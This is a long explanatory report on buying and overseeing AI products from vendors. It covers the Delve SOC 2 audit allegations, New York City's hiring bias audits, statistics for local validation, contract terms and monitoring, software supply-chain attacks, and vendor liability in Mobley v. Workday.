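Delve sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents, and promised that AI would make the process fast. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT to build the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told customers that a human error had exposed the document, that the accusations were false and that their audit reports were still valid.

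On 19 March 2026 a former customer published *Delve*, an investigation of the leaked files, under a pseudonym (DeepDelver, 2026). The former customer alleged that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that accounting firms signed them without doing independent work. Customers could also accept ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

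The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. A search for one stock sentence about security software found it in 493 of them, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. These counts show that the reports came from a shared template, but they do not measure how similar the full texts were, so they do not support the often repeated claim that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. Shared wording is also fairly weak evidence of fraud, since many companies use the same controls and an auditor has little reason to reword the description each time.

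All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the same four controls because, during the period, the company had no security incident, no cyber incident, no significant change in key staff and no loss of a customer. Even if each company had a 95 per cent chance of keeping all its customers for that long, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 1 in 590,000, assuming their losses were unrelated.

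Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its company. An auditor can prepare standard tests in advance, but cannot know the results for a system that nobody has described yet. The finished drafts also contained random letters that someone had typed into the spreadsheet, apparently as a trial, which suggests that a program generated the drafts.

Delve denied the allegations. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said it had "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors reviewed the evidence and issued the final reports. IANS reports that Delve also said customers could choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network were widely used. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the investigation part of a "coordinated smear campaign" built on invented claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

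The statement about signatures does not address the main allegation, that Delve wrote what the auditors signed. A better defence would be that the leaked files were drafts and the auditors did their work afterwards. DeepDelver compared one customer's draft with the final report and found no difference except the auditor's signature, and says the same was true of others. If that is right, the auditors changed nothing, though they might still have checked the evidence and agreed with the drafts.

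The evidence comes from an anonymous, unhappy customer, whose own company knowingly gave its buyers untrue answers about security. That is a reason for caution about the account of Delve's sales calls and motives. It matters less for the counts, because the investigation linked to the leaked reports and other people could repeat the searches.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech. In May, Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) still treated the accusations as allegations, but warned companies not to treat SOC 2 reports as a formality.

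### Signs in the reports

A buyer with one of these reports could have noticed several problems without knowing about the leak:

- **A result that did not match its control.** One control was that the company had cybersecurity insurance. The result said the auditor could not test it because no cyber incidents had occurred, but an auditor can check an insurance policy whether or not anyone has claimed on it.
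- **Vague descriptions.** The reports described the customer's technology as including "database, networking devices, virtual servers, etc.", which would fit almost any software company.
- **Claims wider than the tests.** One customer's report claimed to cover all five subjects, but the auditor's tests covered only security.
- **The wrong auditor's details.** In one draft, the cover named one accounting firm and the opinion carried another firm's licence number.
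- **Security claims that came too early.** Delve let customers publish a web page of completed security measures before they had done any of the work.

Other signs appeared only when someone compared reports. A large buyer can do this easily, because it may have dozens of vendors' reports on file and can search them for a distinctive sentence in a few minutes. If the same sentence appears in several reports, the buyer can compare their test results, where identical wording is more worrying than in the list of controls.

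Asking for the underlying documents also seems to have worked. DeepDelver writes that many large customers never opened the report, but others asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The company had never had such a test and lost several deals while it tried to catch up. This is only one company's experience, but it supports treating a claim without a document as unverified.

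The same company used Delve's software to fill in buyers' security questionnaires. The software took its answers from the ready-made policies, so the completed questionnaires listed tests and safeguards that did not exist. A buyer who received good answers and a good SOC 2 report may have thought they were two separate pieces of evidence, when both came from the same false policies.

### Closer checks on auditors

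Accountants had warned about this market before the investigation. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy described software companies that promised SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours and sent customers to networks of accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, who works for a competing audit firm, said that any five reports from some providers would be "exactly the same" apart from the customer's logo. The article recommends checking the accounting firm's size, qualifications and the results of its peer review, in which other accountants inspect its work. It also warns that a rushed auditor may rely too much on asking the client questions, which is the weakest kind of test under auditing standards.

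The AICPA has since told peer reviewers to look for copied work. A reviewer who sees warning signs may select about five of a firm's SOC 2 engagements and compare their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Examining a single file is often not enough, because a copied report can look reasonable by itself. If the firm did not adapt its work to each client, the engagements count as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to correct its methods or pay for outside reviews.

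This should make copying riskier for accounting firms, but the vendor still usually chooses and pays the auditor, and wants a clean report quickly.

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on new criteria for the controls, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). A separate proposal would update the criteria for the vendor's description of its system (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

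*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have launched a certification for AI systems and agents, which vendors may soon offer as well. The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of these systems' business risks. A buyer should ask the same questions about it as about a SOC 2 report, including which product the assessor examined, whose cases the assessor used, and how many answers were wrong.

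### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make one kind of AI audit compulsory and public through *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). An employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

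The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

These ratios don't show whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that selected applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, which is the best possible result. A low ratio doesn't prove that the tool made mistakes either, because the groups may have differed in experience. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

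The auditor also has a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can omit some historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, found problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of measures and the coverage of demographic groups. They work for a company that sells bias audits, so they benefit from demand for better ones, but they know the practical difficulties first-hand.

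An audit may also use data from several employers. A tool that treats men and women equally across all of a vendor's customers may still favour men at one company whose applicants or job descriptions are unusual. A company that buys a CV screener should therefore repeat the calculation on its own applicants.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audits and 13 had published notices to candidates. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit, because some did not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that replace an employer's judgement or carry substantial weight in the decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that description, and outsiders cannot see how much weight recruiters give to a score.

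An employer can therefore point to human review to argue that the law does not cover its tool, much as a bank might under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing its law on them, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). There may be few published audits partly because cautious employers dropped the tools, rather than because employers broke the law.

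The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit found problems with the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks. According to Employsome, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Staff at the city's 311 helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about AI hiring tools.

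The city agency relied heavily on complaints, but a rejected applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that an algorithm was involved. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

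A published audit is still worth reading because it names the auditor, gives the number of applicants in each group and shows any large differences between groups. But so few employers publish audits that a buyer can infer little about a tool from a missing one.

### Testing the product on the buyer's own cases

Local validation means testing an AI system on the buyer's own cases. It is necessary because the same model can perform differently for two customers, even if the vendor reports its figures honestly.

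Suppose a hospital buys a model that warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate. It warns about 80 per cent of patients who do deteriorate and 10 per cent of those who don't. In the vendor's test, 20 per cent of patients deteriorated, but only 5 per cent do in the hospital that buys it:

| Out of 1,000 patients | Vendor's test | Buyer's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 50 |
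| Correct warnings | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 67% | 30% |

The model has not changed, but seven in ten of its warnings to the buyer's nurses will be false, and the nurses may start to ignore the correct ones. In practice the 80 and 10 per cent figures would probably change too, because hospitals record symptoms differently and treat different patients.

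The insurer could test the claims model like this:

1. **Use recent requests.** Choose closed requests at random from after the vendor finished training the model, so that the model cannot have seen them. Use the insurer's own forms and scanned letters, including the badly scanned ones.
2. **Run the version on sale.** A result for last year's model says little about this year's.
3. **Sample approvals and refusals separately.** Run the model on several thousand requests, which is cheap, then have clinicians judge 300 of its refusals and 300 of its approvals. Wrong approvals matter because they take effect without any review.
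4. **Hide the answers.** Two clinicians judge each case as in the blind second review described earlier. They should not see the insurer's original decision either, because it may have been wrong.
5. **Set limits in advance.** Write down the highest acceptable error rate for each kind of decision before anyone sees the results.
6. **Run the model silently.** For a few weeks, let it process new requests while staff decide them as usual without seeing its output. This can reveal problems that old files hide, such as records that arrive late.

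Two clinicians who each spent ten minutes on each of the 600 cases would need 200 hours in total. That is a lot for a meeting-notes tool but little for a model that will decide thousands of requests a week.

Local validation measures only the model's errors, so the insurer should then test its nurses and the model together, using the seeded errors and comparison groups described earlier.

### How many cases a test needs

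A test without any errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 clean cases, the true error rate could still be about 10 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the insurer needs about 300 clean cases.

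It needs more if the test finds any errors:

| Errors found | Cases needed to support "below 1 per cent" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The insurer should choose the sample size before it starts. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable, a bad model has several chances to pass.

Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations", or invented statements, below 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000. That rate is far too low for a buyer to check this way. To support it, the buyer would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 17 people working for a year.

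In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces over its accuracy claims. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement did not establish the product's real error rate.

A buyer who sees such a figure should ask how many outputs the vendor checked, who checked them and what counted as "severe". A vendor can lower its advertised rate by classifying fewer mistakes as severe. If another AI did the checking, the figure also depends on how many errors that AI missed.

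Casting doubt on a very low error rate takes far fewer cases than confirming it. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding at least one severe error in 1,000 summaries would be about 1 per cent, so a hospital that found one would have good reason to doubt the claim.

A small test can also expose an ordinary exaggeration. In the earlier example, the vendor reported that 2 per cent of refusals were wrong, but the rate among the insurer's older and sicker patients was 8 per cent. If the insurer checked 300 of these patients' refusals, it would expect to find about 24 errors. The plausible range for the true error rate would then be roughly 5 to 12 per cent, which rules out the vendor's figure.

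The sample must include enough cases from each group that matters. If only 30 of 300 cases concern patients with rare diseases, finding no errors in those 30 is still consistent with a true error rate of nearly 10 per cent for that group. The insurer could include more such cases, then give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

Competent clinicians disagree about some requests, so the insurer can claim an error rate below 1 per cent only for clear mistakes, such as a refusal based on another patient's scan.

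### When the vendor refuses a test

A vendor may have good reasons to refuse. Setting up a trial costs money, and the vendor may not want to receive medical records before there is a contract. It may also expect the product to do badly. The buyer can find out which reason applies by offering to remove it:

| The vendor's objection | What the buyer can offer |
|---|---|
| "A trial costs too much" | Pay for a small trial, and deduct the fee from the price if the purchase goes ahead |
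| "We cannot receive patient data" | Remove identifying details, or run the product on the buyer's own computers |
| "Customers could copy our model" | Let the vendor run it and return only the answers |
| "You might judge it unfairly" | Agree on the scoring method first, or have an independent clinician judge disputed cases |
| "Other customers have already tested it" | Ask for their full results and speak to one that stopped using the product |

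If the vendor runs the test, the insurer should withhold the correct answers until it has received the model's answers. It should also send all the cases at once and set a short deadline, so that nobody has time to correct the model's answers by hand.

The insurer can get some evidence even from a sales demonstration by entering an invented request and then changing one detail at a time. Removing the test result that justified the treatment should change the recommendation, but changing only the patient's name should not. US bank supervisors suggested this approach in 2011 for models whose code a bank could not see. Twenty invented requests can reveal a serious fault, though they will not give an error rate.

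If the vendor rejects every kind of test, the buyer can limit what the product does. The insurer could use the claims model only to rank requests by urgency, with staff making every decision. It should not rely on nurses to make up for the missing test, because they would review only the refusals, leaving the approvals unchecked. For a product that can refuse or approve treatment, the insurer should buy from another vendor or keep its existing process.

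## Contract terms and monitoring after the purchase

A test before purchase measures one version of a product on one set of cases, and both can soon change. The vendor may replace the model, switch to another company's servers or add a feature that nobody has examined. For this reason, Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) says one-time due diligence is not enough for AI tools. The buyer's cases can change too. If the insurer takes over a company with older customers, the claims model may make more mistakes even though the model itself has not changed.

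A good contract lets the insurer learn of the vendor's changes and respond to them. Monitoring is meant to detect changes that nobody announces, including changes in the insurer's own cases.

### What to ask for in the contract

| Term | What it lets the insurer do | Likely objection, and a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes to the model, its instructions or its suppliers | Test the change before it affects patients | The vendor updates too often. It could give notice only of changes that alter answers, and report urgent security fixes afterwards |
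| The right to stay on a version | Keep working while it tests the new one | Old versions cost money to run. The vendor could run both for 60 days |
| Access to logs | Find every decision that a faulty version made | Logs might reveal trade secrets. Inputs, answers, times and version numbers are enough |
| Test and audit rights | Repeat its own tests and check the vendor's claims | Every customer would want an audit. One independent auditor could report to all of them |
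| Incident notice | Change passwords or stop sending data | The vendor needs time to investigate. It could warn customers within 24 hours and send details later |
| Limits on data use | Keep patients' records out of models that serve other customers | The vendor needs examples to improve. It could use error reports without identifying details |
| Approval of fourth parties | Object to a new host or underlying model | One customer cannot have a veto. It could have the right to leave without a penalty |
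| Liability | Recover part of the cost of a failure | The vendor cannot control how customers use its answers. It could accept a higher limit for data breaches and unannounced changes |
| Exit | Retrieve its data and move to another product | Helping a departing customer costs money. The contract could fix a price for three months' help |

A vendor that builds on another company's model may be unable to keep an old version running after that company retires it. In that case, the insurer needs enough notice to move elsewhere.

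A strong contract term can weaken during negotiation, as happened with a clause for US federal contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed that contractors give the government access to a new model alongside the old one before replacing the old one. Winvale reports that the minimum period was 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones. After companies objected, the June draft required only "reasonable efforts" to provide this access, according to PilieroMazza. The clause took effect on 19 October, with some further changes requested by industry groups (Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

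Most commercial contracts don't define "major" and "minor" changes, according to the blog tianpan.co (2026). The insurer could define a major change by its effect, for example as one that alters more than 1 per cent of the answers on an agreed set of cases.

Limits on data use need precise wording. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* explains that older clauses letting a vendor "improve" its products can also let it train AI on customers' data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the vendor's deadline for reporting incidents to the customer fit the customer's own legal deadline, such as the GDPR's 72 hours for reporting a breach.

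### What signed contracts contain

Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) is the largest recent count of contract terms. It draws on 16,140 agreements that companies signed using Common Paper's templates. Some were only confidentiality agreements, but the figures here cover contracts for online software. The share of these that prohibited AI training on customers' data rose from under 1 per cent in 2024 to 14 per cent in the year to June 2026. Only 26 per cent included performance targets, which typically cover uptime and response speed, not the accuracy of the service's answers.

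Vendors' liability was usually small. In 96 per cent of the contracts, the general limit equalled the fees paid, though about 10 per cent set no limit for certain cases, mostly extreme ones such as fraud. Some vendors had added terms making the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts:

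| Term | AI vendors' contracts | Comparison contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor claims more rights over data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Vendor limits its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Vendor guarantees that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, so these percentages could be imprecise. They also seem to conflict with Common Paper's finding that only about 3 per cent of contracts had added wording granting training rights. But Common Paper's standard clause already permits training on combined data that contains no identifying details, so a vendor can have that right without added wording.

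*AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from the contract-software company ThoughtRiver, lists audit rights, training restrictions and incident notice among the clauses becoming standard, and accuracy guarantees and liability for invented answers as still contested. Buyers may therefore find it easier to get information about a product than compensation for its mistakes. If a vendor refuses to cover biased or inaccurate answers, National Law Review suggests that the buyer use the refusal to negotiate better ways of detecting them. Neither source counts how often buyers get notice of model changes, the right to stay on a version, or audit rights.

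Minor contract terms can matter as much as liability. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports from interviews that one city was struggling to reach its AI vendor and then learned that its contract allowed only five support calls. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use products behind vendors' paywalls. A buyer who can't try a product before signing should insist on the right to cancel if it fails its first local test.

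### A monitoring routine

Contracts often leave open who watches for declining performance and who checks an update before staff rely on it, according to *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*. The insurer should assume that it must do both:

1. **Keep a fixed test set.** Choose 1,000 closed requests that reflect the insurer's usual mix and have two clinicians agree on the answers. This takes about 333 hours, but each later run needs little staff time. Run the whole set after every announced change, and 100 of the cases every night to detect unannounced ones. Some models vary their answers from run to run, so measure that variation first. Don't give the vendor the correct answers, because it could adjust the product to fit them.
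2. **Sample new cases.** A fixed set cannot reveal that patients have changed. Each month, have clinicians judge 200 recent requests without seeing the model's answers.
3. **Watch what goes in.** Track patients' ages, the treatments they request and the share of scanned documents. These figures can reveal a shift before anyone has judged a case.
4. **Compare complaints, appeals and overrides by type of request.** A problem with one hospital's forms may not show in the total.
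5. **Set triggers for a fresh review.** These should include a new model version, a new supplier, a new use, a security incident and an error rate above the limit.

The limit should allow for chance. If 3 per cent of the model's decisions are normally wrong, a monthly sample of 200 will contain about six errors on average. If the insurer investigates whenever it finds 12 or more, it will have a false alarm only about once every four or five years. If the error rate doubled, roughly half of the monthly samples would reach 12, so the insurer would have about a 90 per cent chance of noticing within three months.

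*Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends deciding in advance which results will require pausing a system, and restarting it only after someone has fixed the problem. Without such a rule, managers may be tempted to keep the system running while they wait for another month of data.

The insurer should also check the renewal date. Common Paper found that 87 per cent of software contracts renew automatically unless one side gives notice, usually 30 days ahead. If a review finishes a week before renewal, it may be too late for the insurer to cancel.

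### An update that passes the vendor's tests

In this invented example, the vendor improves the model and, at the same time, replaces the company that turns scanned letters into text. Only 5 per cent of the requests in the vendor's test are scanned, compared with 30 per cent of the insurer's requests.

| Requests | Errors with the old version | Errors with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 3% | 2% |
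| Scanned | 3% | 10% |
| Vendor's test | 3% | 2.4% |
| Insurer's test set | 3% | 4.4% |

The vendor truthfully announces that errors have fallen by a fifth. On the insurer's 1,000 cases, they rise from 30 to 44.

Because both versions answered the same cases, the insurer can compare them directly. The new version corrects 14 of the old version's errors but makes 28 new ones. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. On scanned requests alone, the new version corrects two errors and makes 23 new ones, a split that would occur about once in 50,000 tests if the two were equally good on those requests.

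Patients' appeals would probably not have revealed the problem to the insurer. With 5,000 requests a week, the update causes 70 extra errors a week. If half of these are wrong refusals and nurses miss half of those, about 18 more patients a week are wrongly refused. At the Medicare Advantage appeal rate, they would file about two appeals, on top of the roughly 210 the insurer would normally receive from 1,800 weekly refusals.

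If the contract allows it, the insurer can stay on the old version until the vendor fixes the scanning. It could also use the new version for typed requests and have staff decide the rest, which would keep the improvement but give staff 1,500 more requests a week. Without notice or a right to stay on the old version, all 5,000 requests would go through the new one from the first day. The nightly run should still detect the change, because about four in 100 answers would change.

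### Rehearsing the switch-off

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that health systems need both the contractual right and the practical means to pause an AI system or return to an earlier version. The right is of little use if only the vendor can make the change and the vendor can't be reached.

The insurer also needs enough staff to decide requests without AI. If a clinician takes ten minutes per request, 5,000 requests a week take about 833 hours. The insurer has 11 reviewers at work each day, and each can do five hours of careful review, for a total of 275 hours in a five-day week. They could decide 1,650 requests, and the other 3,350 would wait.

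The insurer therefore needs a plan before anything goes wrong. It could return to the previous version of the model, approve cheap and low-risk treatments under a simple rule, and have clinicians decide urgent cases first. Twice a year, staff should switch the model off for an afternoon, time the shutdown and check that refusal letters stop going out. They should also practise restarting it, since requests will have built up in the meantime.

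### Attacks through other companies' software

In 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login details and was found and removed within hours. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Reports that the data included clients' datasets were unconfirmed.

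LiteLLM was a fourth party to Mercor's clients, but a clause requiring approval of subcontractors might not have covered it, because it was a free library and Mercor had not hired anyone. A questionnaire or annual audit could not have detected code that existed for only a few hours, and tests of Mercor's work would not have found it either.

Some checks could have limited the damage. Companies that waited a few days before installing new releases would have avoided this code. Login details that expired quickly and opened only one system would have been less useful to the thieves. Clients could also have sent Mercor less data and required it to delete old files. Prompt notice would have let them replace any shared passwords, but not recover stolen data.

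An earlier attack shows why waiting to update isn't always safe. In 2023 the Cl0p ransomware gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer tool, and breached hundreds of organisations, affecting nearly 100 million people. A company that delays updates needs a faster route for security fixes, because delay leaves such flaws open for longer. Deleting files after each transfer would have reduced what the thieves could take. A questionnaire would not reveal a flaw that the supplier doesn't know about.

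### Who answers for harm

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in northern California is considering whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In January 2024 the court found that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, according to Law and the Workplace (2024). In July it let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as employers' agent, because employers had allegedly given Workday their usual job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interviews.

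In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim together (Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025)). In June 2026 it also let claims under California law proceed. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discriminatory conduct.

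The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked it to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that customers choose and configure the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the tools ever scored most of the people in the group. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

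Much as in the SCHUFA case, the defence that recruiters decide is stronger if they assess applicants themselves than if they follow the ranking. Logs of which features scored which applicants would also help to settle who belongs in the group. Workday says that the data from the case contains no ages, which would make age bias hard to measure.

Even if Workday is liable, its customers may be too. The court said in July 2024 that employers cannot escape liability by handing hiring to someone else (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). Since October 2026, Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

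A contract can determine who pays, but *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes that companies cannot use one to change the roles that the AI Act gives them. The contract may also cap what the vendor pays. If an employer has paid €50,000 for a CV screener and a discrimination claim costs it €2 million, the usual cap would leave the employer with at least €1.95 million to pay, unless the contract makes an exception for such claims.

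## Whether vetting vendors reduces harm

Contracts often leave the buyer to pay for most of the damage when an AI product fails, so buyers need to know whether vetting makes failures less likely. Vetting can reduce harm only if it finds problems and the buyer then rejects the product, limits its use or gets the vendor to fix it. Even then, harm may not fall. An insurer that rejects a flawed claims model may go back to relying on overworked staff who make more mistakes than the model.

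There is some evidence that vetting finds problems, but very little about what buyers do once they find them. No published study seems to have compared the harm from vetted and unvetted AI vendors.

Such a study would be hard to do, partly because companies seldom disclose AI failures. Even cyberattacks and breaches are reported inconsistently, according to *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022). Buyers who vet carefully also differ from those who don't in other ways. They may give reviewers more time, which would make vetting look more effective than it is. But they may vet their riskiest vendors most thoroughly, which would make it look less effective.

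Serious failures are also rare for any one company. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* covers about 12,000 insured organisations, which had cyber incidents at a rate of 2.35 per cent a year between 2018 and 2021. If AI failures were equally rare and vetting halved them, researchers would have to follow about 2,000 vetted and 2,000 unvetted vendors for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

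### Whether vetting finds problems

The closest evidence on AI is in *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2023), which presents a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group of 1,240 people at organisations with revenues of at least $100 million. Of the organisations that used seven methods to evaluate third-party AI, 51 per cent uncovered lapses, compared with 24 per cent of those that used three (BCG, 2023). A fifth of the organisations that used third-party AI did not evaluate its risks at all.

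More methods probably uncover more problems, but that may not explain the whole gap. Organisations that use more AI have more that can go wrong, and may use more methods for that reason. Others may have added methods after a failure. The methods also included contract terms requiring vendors to follow responsible-AI principles, and such terms can't uncover problems by themselves.

The number of failures an organisation finds is also hard to interpret. In the same survey, 32 per cent of organisations whose AI came under more general regulations reported failures, compared with 38 per cent of the others. The first group may have had fewer failures or just noticed fewer.

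Another result, that 55 per cent of AI failures came from third-party tools, does not show that bought AI is worse. Brown points out in *Third-party AI tools pose increasing risks for organizations* that more than half of the organisations used only third-party tools. Any AI failure at those organisations had to involve a vendor's product.

A later edition of the survey, completed in 2025 with 1,221 respondents, covered responsible-AI programmes more broadly. BCG gives no new figure for evaluation methods and lapses. It reports that 85 per cent of respondents were implementing a responsible-AI programme, but only 25 per cent had a fully mature one. Testing was often underdeveloped or missing.

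*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct but preliminary evidence. It presents a framework for outside reviews of AI, which in early tests identified problems specific to the system under review.

### Whether buyers act on what they find

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often buyers reject or drop a vendor over concerns about its AI. CXOTech Magazine suggests that companies ask what share of supplier decisions their risk assessments influenced. Vetting could be useful even if buyers reject few vendors, because they may persuade vendors to fix faults instead.

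The insurer could measure this with little effort. Before vetting starts, the department that wants a product would write down which one it would buy and how it would use it, and the insurer would later compare this with the final decision. If 40 assessments in a row left the choice of product, the contract and the planned use unchanged, then either every product was sound or the assessments were mostly paperwork.

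Buyers may also hesitate to act on information they do not trust. *How AI Vendors Are Reshaping Third-Party Risk Management* (Today's General Counsel, 2026) reports that only 15 per cent of leaders in a KPMG survey that year had high confidence in the data behind their vendor-risk programmes. In an older survey, 14 per cent of professionals were highly confident that vendors answered questionnaires accurately (Help Net Security, *The current state of third-party risk management*).

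Vendors may be slow to fix a fault even after someone finds it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that only 23 per cent of third parties fully fixed missing or badly secured multifactor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password) on their cloud accounts. They took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. A buyer that notes such a fault and signs the contract anyway is exposed until the vendor fixes it.

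### Whether ratings and certificates predict breaches

Research on cybersecurity is further ahead, partly because insurers keep records of incidents. Bitsight sells security ratings based on what it can observe from outside a company, such as how quickly the company installs software fixes. Marsh McLennan compared companies' ratings at the start of each year with their incidents during the year:

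| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top group |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 |
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 times |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 times |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 times |
| 300 to 500 | 4.8 times |

Bitsight supplied the ratings and benefits from the result, but Marsh McLennan did the analysis without giving Bitsight access to its incident data.

The ratings can help a buyer decide which vendors to examine first, but a low rating is a weak reason to reject one. The top group's incident rate must have been below the average of 2.35 per cent, which means the bottom group's was at most about 11 per cent. So in a given year, at least about nine in ten of the lowest-rated companies had no incident.

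A better security rating may not prevent breaches. *Risky Business* (2019) found that companies with weaknesses visible from outside tend to have more security incidents, but suggests that "security immaturity" causes both. A company that neglects the weaknesses outsiders can see probably neglects other things too. If it fixed only the visible ones, its rating would improve, but it might not be much safer.

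Small AI vendors can be hard to rate this way because scans of internet addresses often provide little data on small companies. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) shows that the technologies visible on a company's website can also help predict breaches.

Formal reports on a company's controls may be less informative than ratings. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, studied reports under the US law on listed companies' financial controls. In Westland's model, the most informative kind of negative report was associated with about 8.5 per cent more breaches, which would mean about 2.55 incidents a year per 100 companies instead of 2.35. A SOC 2 report might predict breaches better because it concerns data security directly, but Westland did not test that.

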